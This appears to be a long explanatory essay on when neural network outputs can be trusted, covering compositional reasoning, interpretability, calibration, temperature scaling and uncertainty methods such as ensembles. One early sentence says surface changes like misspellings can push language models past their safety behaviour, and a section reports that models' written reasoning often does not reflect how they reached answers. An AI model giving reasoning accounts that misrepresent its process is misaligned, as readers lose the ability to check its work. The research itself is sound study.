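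Newer models have replaced these, and AI systems now write long mathematical proofs that pass a computer's check. So it is no longer true in general that neural networks can't do long compositional reasoning. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that systematic behaviour is no longer good evidence that a mind works with symbols. They still see a gap between networks and people, though it is smaller than ever. Misspellings, capital letters or a change of tone can lead language models to give unsafe replies that they would otherwise avoid.

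Length still matters on some tasks. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro fell as medical questions required longer chains of facts. A much smaller model, specifically trained on such chains, did best on the longest questions, which needed five links, and answered 89.33% of them correctly. That figure doesn't show which answers are wrong, though about one in nine is.

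### Whether tests of the pieces say anything about the whole

Even if a model usually combines pieces correctly, we may still be unable to tell whether it has done so in a particular case. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Capture Compositionality in Arithmetic Reasoning?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2023) trained T5 models to do small calculations and, separately, to pick out the value of a named variable. The models scored at least 99.5% on the kinds of problem they had trained on, but got only about a third right on problems that required both skills.

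A more recent experiment shows a similar gap in language models trained by reinforcement learning. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used tasks such as inserting items into an ordered list, and trained one version of a model on single operations and another on sequences of them. In the hardest tasks, the model had to work through separate branches and merge the results. Both versions were nearly perfect on the single operations, so testing only those would not have revealed their failures on the combined tasks. As the combined problems grew, the accuracy of the version trained on single operations soon dropped to almost zero. The other version did much better, but its accuracy also fell sharply on larger problems.

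Testing a model on new combinations of operations can overstate its ability to combine them. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, gave small transformers a string of letters and a list of operations to apply to it, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. They tested the models on lists that had not appeared in training, but a new list can be equivalent to one that did. For example, sorting the letters and then keeping the most frequent one gives the same result as doing those steps in the reverse order. For models trained only on final results, accuracy rose from almost zero when no test list had an equivalent in training to about 80% when all of them did. The models' apparent skill at new combinations was mostly recognition of familiar tasks in a different form.

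Pruthi and colleagues also trained models to write out the result of every operation. In one set-up, the operations were random substitutions of letters, so no two lists of operations had the same effect. Models trained only on final results got 0% right on new lists, even with just two operations. Models that wrote out every step were nearly perfect as long as the number of operations stayed the same, but their accuracy dropped when operations appeared in positions where they had been rare in training. The experiments mostly used very small networks, and the percentages don't apply to commercial models. Still, writing out the steps made these models' answers better and gave readers intermediate results to check.

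### Meaningful parts can be hard to check too

Symbolic systems have some of the same difficulties. Platzer grants that people can interpret the parts of these systems in principle, though not always at the scale required. A person who spent ten seconds on each line of a ten-million-line proof would need about 14 years of full-time work. A computer can check the proof much faster by comparing each line with the permitted rules, which doesn't require knowing what the symbols mean. People still have to judge whether the premises are true and whether the proved statement is the one they wanted.

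Readable parts don't make mistakes obvious either. People write ordinary programs in instructions that other programmers can read, and the programs still contain mistakes. Platzer's list of the successes of symbolic methods includes the discovery of bugs in a standard library of the Java programming language and in ACAS X, a system designed to prevent collisions between aircraft. Programmers found these bugs by applying formal methods, which work on programs because each instruction has a precise definition. Such definitions are an advantage of symbolic systems, but they help find mistakes only when someone applies these methods.

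False premises are harder to deal with. An engineer might add an exception for penguins to the rule that birds fly, but Platzer points out that the exception also fails if Tweety the penguin has found a jet pack. He thinks it is nearly infeasible to write down everything relevant about the world. A medical expert system could print a flawless derivation of a diagnosis from a rule that doesn't hold for the patient. This would be better for her than an unexplained answer only if her doctor knew of the exception and could therefore object to the rule on reading it.

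### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text seems to have the meaning that the weights lack. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. One way to test faithfulness is to find which steps the answer depends on.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested the reasoning steps of a range of models. It counted a step as necessary if the answer depended on it, and as sufficient if that step alone was enough to recover the answer. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, and at most 2% were sufficient. On medical exam questions, only 24% of its steps were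 necessary. In DeepSeek-R1, also trained to reason, the share of necessary steps ranged from over 90% on school mathematics to 40% on judging whether film reviews were positive.

The results show that a reader can't assume each written step contributed to the answer. But a low figure doesn't prove that the written reasoning had no effect, because a model may be able to work out an erased step again from the question. Short or easy problems also need fewer steps, which may explain the result for the film reviews.

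How much this matters depends on whether the reader treats the steps as an argument to check or as a report of how the model reached its answer. If the steps form a complete argument from premises the reader accepts, it doesn't matter how the model produced them. Bob can check each line of an algebra solution, for example. Mathematicians often guess a result before they can prove it, and that doesn't make the proof less valid. But if the model writes "the shadow on the scan suggests a tumour", that step is a judgement most patients can't check. They would be relying on the text as a report of what led to the diagnosis, and an unfaithful report could hide that the model used a shortcut, such as the style of the image.

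Wrong steps are also an imperfect sign of a wrong answer. Dziri and colleagues looked at a model's correct answers to multiplications of a four-digit by a two-digit number, a size it had not trained on, and found that 82.3% contained at least one error in the written calculation. A faulty calculation fails to support an answer without showing that the answer is false. Checking long reasoning by hand also takes time, so developers train other models to grade the steps, but those models make errors too.

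### Looking inside the network

A network may still have meaningful parts that are larger than a single weight. A single transistor in a computer running a logic prover doesn't mean anything about rain either, but the prover has meaningful parts at a higher level because engineers designed each level of the machine to behave in a known way. Nobody designed such levels into a trained network, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to discover whether they exist.

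Griffiths and colleagues review findings that language models contain components that copy earlier words, and that these work with other components in groups called circuits. For example, given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers traced this to a circuit in which some components detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining one. So although single weights have no meaning that people can state, some larger parts of a network do.

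In this case, a researcher can use interpretability to verify that "Mary" came from a sensible procedure and not from something like a tendency to name women second. But anyone who can read the sentence already knows that "Mary" is right. The circuit also stops working after small changes in sentence structure, so an explanation of one answer may not hold for the next. None of the findings in the review gives readers a way to confirm a particular answer they don't already know. Platzer adds that people can easily fool the methods that explain image classifiers.

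Interpretability has been more useful for explaining failures. In their study of SCAN, Lake and Baroni compared the internal states that commands produced in the network. On a scale where 1 means two states point in the same direction, "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, while "jump" and its closest match had only 0.15. The network had not learned to represent "jump" as similar to "run", which helps explain why it failed on the command "jump twice". Newer work, such as *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), compares a model's written reasoning with its internal computation.

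A good interpretability tool might reveal that the classifier that learned darkness instead of rain had answered "raining" because the image was dark. That would be a strong reason to distrust the answer, although it might still be raining. If the tool showed instead that the network had responded to streaks in front of a street lamp, the user would have more reason to believe the answer, but would still need to know how often the network mistakes snow or scratches on the lens for rain.

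## Can the network's own confidence be trusted?

A classifier that answers "raining" also gives that answer a softmax value, such as 95%. If this value were reliable, a user could decide how much to trust the answer without looking inside the network. Softmax makes any raw scores look like probabilities, so whether the 95% is reliable depends on how training shaped those scores.

### What training does to confidence

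Developers usually train classifiers to reduce a quantity called cross-entropy. For one example it equals $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. In principle this should produce honest probabilities. Suppose 70 of 100 indistinguishable photos show rain. The network has to give all of them the same probability of rain $p$, and its average loss is

$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

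If a network answers yes-or-no questions with confidence $p$ and is right 70% of the time, its average log loss is $-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$. The loss is lowest when confidence matches accuracy, at $p = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. At $p = 0.99$ it is 1.39. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) points out that good calibration is guaranteed only at the minimum of the loss and with unlimited data.

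In real training sets, nearly every photo differs from the others in some pixels and has a single label, so a large network can learn nearly all the labels. After that, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. The loss on a correct answer is 0.105 at 90% confidence, 0.010 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%. Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer network that sorted small photos into 100 classes. Late in training, its error rate on test photos fell from 29% to 27%, but its cross-entropy on them rose because its probability estimates got worse.

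This kind of overfitting may not be the whole explanation. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites theoretical work on simpler models in which calibration does not steadily worsen as the number of parameters grows.

### The highest softmax value as a warning sign

A number can be wrong as a probability and still help to find errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested the simplest possible score, the highest softmax value, on three standard image collections:

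| Images | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 86% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos, 10 classes) | 5.0% | 80% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 (photos, 100 classes) | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 |

A user who trusted the 86% confidence would be badly misled about the wrong digits. Correct answers usually had even higher confidence, so the ranking was good, but not good enough to identify errors cleanly. On CIFAR-10, if one flags the least confident answers and averages over possible cut-offs, about 43% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers, so more than half the flags are false alarms.

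The digit network also gave images of random noise an average confidence of 91%. Real digits mostly scored higher, so confidence distinguished digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. Subtler differences were harder to detect. A network trained to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* gave words from weblogs an average confidence of 93%, and its confidence distinguished them from newspaper words with an AUROC of only 0.61.

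Ten years later, this baseline is still in use. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), it detected the errors of a ten-class image classifier with an AUROC of 0.923.

### Overconfidence, and sometimes the reverse

Guo and colleagues made overconfidence a well-known problem in 2017. Earlier research had found that the small networks of 2005 were well calibrated on yes-or-no questions. The newer, more accurate networks they tested usually had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. Their 110-layer network reached 0.165 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.049 for a much older five-layer design on the same photos. Calibration worsened when they made networks deeper or wider, or weakened weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small, but they did not claim to have shown that these changes caused the problem.

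Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models from 16 families and found that some of the newest broke this trend, being both highly accurate and well calibrated. Vision Transformers, which apply the design behind language models to patches of an image, were among the best. Neither model size nor the amount of training data fully explained the difference in calibration. In one family, a 300-fold increase in the data used for initial training left ECE almost unchanged after a standard correction, at about 0.018. They also found that, within one family, ECE could appear to rise or fall with accuracy depending on how many bins they used.

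Some later models were underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested a model called ConvNeXt on ImageNet, a collection of photos in a thousand classes. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. An older Vision Transformer was right only 81.8% of the time but had a lower ECE, 0.038.

Newer designs can also be overconfident, though. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared five designs, including a small ConvNeXt and a Vision Transformer, on familiar and unfamiliar subtypes of each class. In every case ECE was close to average confidence minus accuracy, so the networks were overconfident. The classifier in *ShiftGuard* was also overconfident, with an average confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4%. Without checked answers, a user who sees a confidence of 95% can't tell whether it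 is too high or too low.

### Temperature scaling

With checked answers, developers can correct a general tendency towards too much or too little confidence by adjusting one number. The method is temperature scaling. It divides every raw score $z_k$ by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax, so the new confidence is

$$q = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a network gives "raining" a score of 4 and "not raining" a score of 1. Softmax turns these into 95% and 5%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 gives 2 and 0.5, which softmax turns into 82% and 18%. The answer is still "raining", because dividing all scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. Temperatures above 1 lower confidence and temperatures below 1 raise it.

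To choose $T$, developers take labelled examples that the network did not train on, called a calibration set. They run the network on them once, keep its weights fixed, and find the temperature that gives the lowest average cross-entropy. Suppose a calibration set has 100 photos, and the chosen answer always leads by 3 points, as in the example, and is right 82 times. The best temperature is then about 2, because it lowers the confidence to 82%.

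The same loss that causes overconfidence can then correct it because only a single number, the temperature $T$, is being fitted, and a single number is unlikely to overfit, as Mattei and Loureiro explain. Even so, a calibration set can be too small. If the network happens to get every example in it right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the network ends up 100% confident in every answer. One safeguard they mention is to rule out temperatures below 1.

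Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective. It cut the ECE of their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013. A more flexible correction, with about ten thousand adjustable numbers, overfitted the calibration set and raised ECE to 0.255. Temperature scaling also works for underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues used it to reduce ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016.

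The method can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same raw scores, and neither can any other relabelling of confidence. All 100 photos in the imaginary calibration set get 82%, including the 18 that the network got wrong. With more than two classes, a new temperature can slightly change how the photos rank by confidence, but it adds no information about an individual photo.

### When the inputs change

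The correction assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the calibration set and the later inputs come from the same distribution. Suppose fog gets on the camera lens. The chosen answer still leads by 3 points, but it is right only 60 times in 100. A temperature of 2 still gives a confidence of 82%. A temperature of about 7.4 would lower it to 60%, but developers would need labelled foggy photos to find that temperature.

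In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared many methods on shifted data. According to Minderer and colleagues, accuracy and calibration both got worse, and a method that improved calibration on familiar inputs didn't necessarily improve it on unfamiliar ones.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar result after fitting temperatures on clear satellite images and then adding artificial cloud. Under cloud, temperature scaling raised ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pretrained on satellite data and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose networks.

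Temperature scaling can also do harm. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. The temperatures were below 1, so they made the networks more confident. ECE changed little and in no consistent direction, but confidence in wrong answers rose. Hekler and colleagues found a similar problem with EVA, another underconfident ImageNet model. On the most heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling increased its ECE by 0.034. A plausible reason is that scaling removed underconfidence that had partly offset the network's lower accuracy on those images.

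A network's confidence scores remain more reliable for ranking its answers than as literal percentages. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), the highest softmax value still detected errors with an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.86 on ImageNet photos with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photos selected because an earlier network misclassified them, the AUROC fell to 0.70.

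### A football that is certainly a grapefruit

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a large class of networks, confidence generally rises as inputs become less like the training data, though one might expect it to fall. The class consists of ReLU networks, in which the nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero, and some close variants.

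A tiny example shows the mechanism. Imagine a network that distinguishes lemons from grapefruit by their diameter $d$ in centimetres, and that learned from fruit between 5 and 12 cm wide. Its raw scores are

$$z_{\text{grapefruit}} = \max(0,\, d - 8), \qquad z_{\text{lemon}} = \max(0,\, 8 - d)$$

It has no class for anything else. Here is its confidence in "grapefruit" for two grapefruit and a football:

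| Object | Diameter | Lead in score | Confidence | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grapefruit | 9 cm | 1 | 73% | 62% |
| Large grapefruit | 12 cm | 4 | 98% | 88% |
| Football | 22 cm | 14 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Above 8 cm, the lead grows by one point for every centimetre and never stops growing. Larger ReLU networks behave in the same way because they are piecewise linear. They divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. If we take an input $x$ and multiply it by a larger and larger factor $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the scores follow straight lines, and lines with different slopes move apart without limit. So for almost every $x$,

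$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty}\, \max_k\, \text{softmax}\bigl(f(\alpha x)\bigr)_k = 1$$

where $f$ gives the raw scores. The proof requires that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

Temperature scaling doesn't solve this. A temperature of 2 halves the football's lead, but a ball with a lead of 28 points would then get the same confidence the football had before scaling. Rejecting answers with low confidence doesn't help either, because the football has a higher score than any real grapefruit.

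Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't be infinitely far from the training data and the theorem doesn't directly apply. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the effect on random noise images. They brightened each one until a network's confidence reached 99.9%, then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range. For networks trained on four image collections, confidence was still above 95% on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

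A network can be trained to give all classes equal probabilities when its input is noise. In one experiment, this training lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on ordinary noise from 83% to 10%, the lowest value possible with ten classes, without reducing accuracy. On photos from CIFAR-100, which show other kinds of object, average confidence fell only from 76.4% to 76.1%.

Layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers within a layer and is standard in transformers, can stop a network's scores from growing without limit. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks a single such step keeps the expected output bounded, however extreme the input. Small experiments with ordinary networks gave similar results, but a bounded score can still be high enough for near-certainty.

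Overlap, where a network's last layer represents unfamiliar inputs much like familiar ones, may be a bigger problem than extreme inputs. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports experiments in which overlap explained more of the failure than extrapolation did. To the fruit network, a 9 cm orange is identical to a 9 cm grapefruit, so the orange also gets 73%. Similarly, a classifier that learned darkness instead of rain would be just as confident about a dry night as about a rainy one.

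### What 60% means for one patient

Even when new cases resemble the calibration set and the scores are perfectly calibrated, a score can be wrong for individuals. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 60% to a group of people, of whom 60% do have cancer. The group could consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. The average would then be 60%, but that figure would be wrong for every person in the group.

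They call the resulting error the grouping loss. In expectation, the Brier score is the sum of three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

In the example with equal subgroups, the Brier score is 0.24 and the calibration loss is zero. The grouping loss is 0.16, because the true risks of 100% and 20% each differ from the predicted 60% by 0.4, and 0.4 squared is 0.16. The remaining 0.08 is the uncertainty that would remain even if the classifier gave everyone their true risk. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in modern image and language networks, notably under distribution shift. They could estimate only a lower bound, by comparing groups of similar inputs with the same score.

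A good calibration plot doesn't show whether a confidence score can pick out errors. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared two scores for the same answers about images. Their calibration plots looked the same, but one had an AUROC of 0.92 and the other 0.49, no better than chance.

If a network gives a patient a calibrated 60% chance of having cancer, the fair odds that she has it are three to two, provided that her doctor knows nothing else about her and that she comes from the population on which the developers checked the scores. Suppose a further test could show which subgroup she belongs to, and her risk would then be either 100% or 20%. Her doctor could not tell from the score alone that such a test would be worth doing.

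## What do Bayesian methods and ensembles add?

Training a second network on the same examples can provide information that the first network's softmax values don't contain. In Platzer's training photos, every rainy scene was also dark. A network that detects darkness fits them perfectly, and so does one that detects streaks of rain. Given a photo of a dry night, the darkness network outputs "raining" and the streak network outputs "not raining", and each may be 99% confident. Their disagreement is the only sign that the training photos didn't determine which answer is right.

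A large network has so many weights that many different settings of them fit the same training data. When those settings give different answers for a new input, the training data did not determine the answer. Bayesian methods and ensembles use this variation to estimate uncertainty. The methods differ in how they find several good settings and in how much computing they need.

### A distribution over weights

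A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Its designers start with a prior, $P(w)$, which states how plausible each setting $w$ of the weights is before training. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data $D$ to give the posterior:

$$P(w \mid D) \propto P(D \mid w)\,P(w)$$

Settings that give the training labels a high probability become more probable themselves. For a new input $x$, the network averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior:

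$$P(y \mid x, D) = \int P(y \mid x, w)\,P(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, compare this to using infinitely many networks at once. Nobody can compute the average exactly for a network of practical size. Their method, Bayes by Backprop, therefore replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$, in which every weight has its own bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Training repeats three steps:

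1. Draw a random number $\varepsilon$ for each weight from a standard bell curve, and set the weight to $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$.
2. Run training examples through the network with these weights and compute a cost. The cost rises when the correct labels get low probabilities and when $q$ moves away from the prior.
3. Work backwards to find which small changes in each $\mu$ and $\sigma$ would reduce the cost, and make them.

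To answer a question, the program draws several sets of weights from $q$ and averages their predictions. The network stores two numbers per weight, so it is twice the usual size, and with ten draws each answer takes ten times as much computation.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) points out that the quality of a Bayesian network's uncertainty estimate depends on how good the approximation is and on whether the prior is right. Choosing a prior is hard for the reason Platzer gave. If nobody can say what a weight in the middle of a network means, nobody can say which values of it are plausible, so designers choose priors largely for convenience. Blundell and colleagues, for example, used a mixture of a wide and a narrow bell curve, both centred on zero.

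### Dropout left switched on

Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation because it works with networks that developers have already trained. Dropout is a common way to reduce overfitting. At each training step, the program sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero, so the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch dropout off after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on. The same photo goes through the network many times with different units switched off. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread measures the uncertainty. This method adds no weights to the network, but each prediction requires many runs.

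Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout amounts to fitting an approximation to a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. They demonstrated Monte Carlo dropout on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, Hawaii. For a date far outside the training data, an ordinary dropout network predicted a senseless value with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout also gave a senseless value, but its predictions were spread widely enough for a user to see that the value was unreliable.

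Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt the Bayesian interpretation of Monte Carlo dropout, because a posterior has to depend on the data, whereas developers often fix the share of units to drop in advance. They find it more plausible that the method averages many networks that share weights. Under either interpretation, the repeated runs use different networks. When one language model is asked the same question several times, the weights stay the same and only the choice of tokens varies.

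### Several networks trained from scratch

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the deep ensemble as a simpler alternative. Developers train several copies of a network, five by default, each with different random starting weights and a different random order of examples. They then average the copies' predicted probabilities. They don't need to choose a prior, and they hardly have to change the training program. But five copies take five times as much computation to train and run, and five times as much storage, which is a serious obstacle for a language model with a trillion weights.

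Every copy trains on the full training set. An older technique trains each copy on a random resample of the data, but each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the technique made the results worse.

Researchers have since developed many variants that need less computation. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) has separate categories for efficient approximations of ensembles and for methods that treat only the last layer as uncertain or need only a single run.

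### Splitting the uncertainty in two

With several predictions for the same input, it is possible to calculate how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. The calculation uses entropy, which measures how spread out a list of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Even odds between two answers have an entropy of one bit, and certainty has an entropy of zero. Suppose $M$ members of an ensemble give the probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_M$, with average $\bar p$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p) = \sum_k p_{mk} \log_2 (p_{mk}/\bar p_k)$, measures how far member $m$ is from the average. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are identical. Averaging it over the members gives

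$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_{mk}\log_2 p_{mk} - \sum_k \bar p_k \log_2 \bar p_k$$

The first term on the right is minus the members' average entropy, and the last term, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the average. Rearranging,

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{read as aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{read as epistemic}}$$

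Here are three cases with two members and the answers "raining" and "not raining":

| Chance of rain, member A | Chance of rain, member B | Total (bits) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 20% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The averaged prediction is 50% in each case, so a user who saw only that number couldn't tell the cases apart. When both members give 50%, the case is like a coin toss, and more training photos of the same kind probably wouldn't help. When one gives 100% and the other 0%, it is like the question about "kichwa", which a dictionary would settle. The darkness and streak networks, each 99% confident in opposite answers, have 0.08 bits of average entropy and 0.92 bits of disagreement.

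Networks that predict a quantity, such as a temperature, allow a similar split. If each member gives a mean and a variance, the total variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means.

The equation follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any lists of probabilities, even those from untrained networks. Reading its terms as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty requires assuming that the members represent the settings that the data leave plausible. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain that when the Bayesian calculation is exact, the disagreement equals the expected regret, which is the expected amount by which the network's log loss on this input exceeds that of the best possible predictor.

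### The same information from one run

Evidential networks aim to provide both kinds of uncertainty without repeated runs. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced softmax with a layer that gives each of the $K$ classes an amount of evidence $e_k$, which can be zero but not negative. The probability of a class and the overall uncertainty $u$ are then

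$$\hat p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_k (e_k + 1)$$

With ten classes and no evidence, $S$ is 10, every class gets 10%, and the uncertainty is 1. With 40 units of evidence for a single class, $S$ is 50, that class gets 82%, and the uncertainty falls to 0.2. The formulas are based on a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that narrows as evidence accumulates. Training rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises evidence for wrong ones.

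Sensoy and colleagues illustrated the idea by rotating a handwritten 1. An ordinary network classified it as a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees, with high softmax values. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the method to quantities. Their network has four outputs, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, from which they calculate

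$$\text{prediction} = \gamma, \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

$\nu$ acts as a count of imaginary observations behind the prediction. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a car at 20 metres, with $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 8$ and $\nu = 4$. The aleatoric variance is 4, a standard deviation of two metres, and the epistemic variance is 1, a standard deviation of one metre. In speed tests, the evidential network took about one millisecond. Dropout and ensembles, with five samples each, took three to four milliseconds even though the samples ran in parallel.

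It is doubtful that these outputs measure what their names suggest. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should shrink towards zero on familiar inputs as training data grow. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that a wide class of evidential training methods instead pushes the network towards a fixed target. In the simplest case, the total evidence approaches $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a setting the developers choose. With ten classes, $\lambda = 0.01$ leads to an uncertainty of 10/110, or 9%, and $\lambda = 0.1$ leads to 50%, regardless of how much data the network trained on. A similar argument holds for Sensoy's own version, but without such a simple formula. In experiments, the epistemic estimates stayed nearly constant as training sets grew, even though accuracy rose.

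Other critics reached similar conclusions about evidential deep learning. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) describes its uncertainty measures as relative rather than absolute, so they may rank inputs by uncertainty without giving a meaningful amount of it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) calls the version that predicts quantities a heuristic.

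Some defenders accept that description. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses evidential learning as a practical stand-in for uncertainty, with safeguards to keep the model from becoming falsely certain. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) replies that the designers intended uncertainty to be high away from the training data. That is a reasonable case for using the method to flag unfamiliar inputs, which is also how Shen and colleagues think people should use it. But the method doesn't help a developer find out whether more data would make an answer more reliable. For that, they recommend training one network to imitate the spread of answers from several others. The single network answers quickly, but the others must be trained too.

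### When the inputs changed

Ovadia and colleagues compared most of these methods in 2019, before evidential networks were common. They distorted test photos in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of strength each. The table gives the median ECE over these distorted versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
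|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Bayesian network | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Ensembles had the clearest advantage on the harder distortions. Each had ten networks, but five gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come merely from their size.

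The Bayesian network did best on shifted handwritten digits, although it was the least accurate method on normal ones. It was hard to get working on larger tasks. When Ovadia and colleagues predicted clicks on advertisements, its median ECE was 0.254, compared with 0.097 for plain softmax. Ensembles had a median ECE of 0.100, so they didn't improve calibration there either.

Even the best method could be badly overconfident. In one test, networks that had learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria received DNA sequences from those ten and from 60 unknown classes. The networks could only choose among the ten, so every answer about an unknown class was wrong. Of the answers the best method gave with at least 90% confidence, less than 65% were right.

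The ranking of methods also depends on the data. Fraunhofer's *How to teach an AI to question itself* reports that ensembles were the best of four methods on CIFAR-10 when enough computing power was available, but that the results were less clear on German traffic signs and handwritten digits.

### Members that make the same mistake

Suppose each of five networks is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, their majority vote would be wrong on only 0.9% of the questions. If they all failed on the same questions, the vote would still be wrong on 10%, and all five would agree on every wrong answer. Real ensembles fall between these two cases.

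Members of a deep ensemble share the same design and training data, and *DICE* (2021) notes that they differ only through random initialization and chance events during training. The benefit of adding members therefore levels off quickly. Five classifiers trained on Platzer's photos could all learn to detect darkness, and five trained on lemons and grapefruit could all label the football with near certainty.

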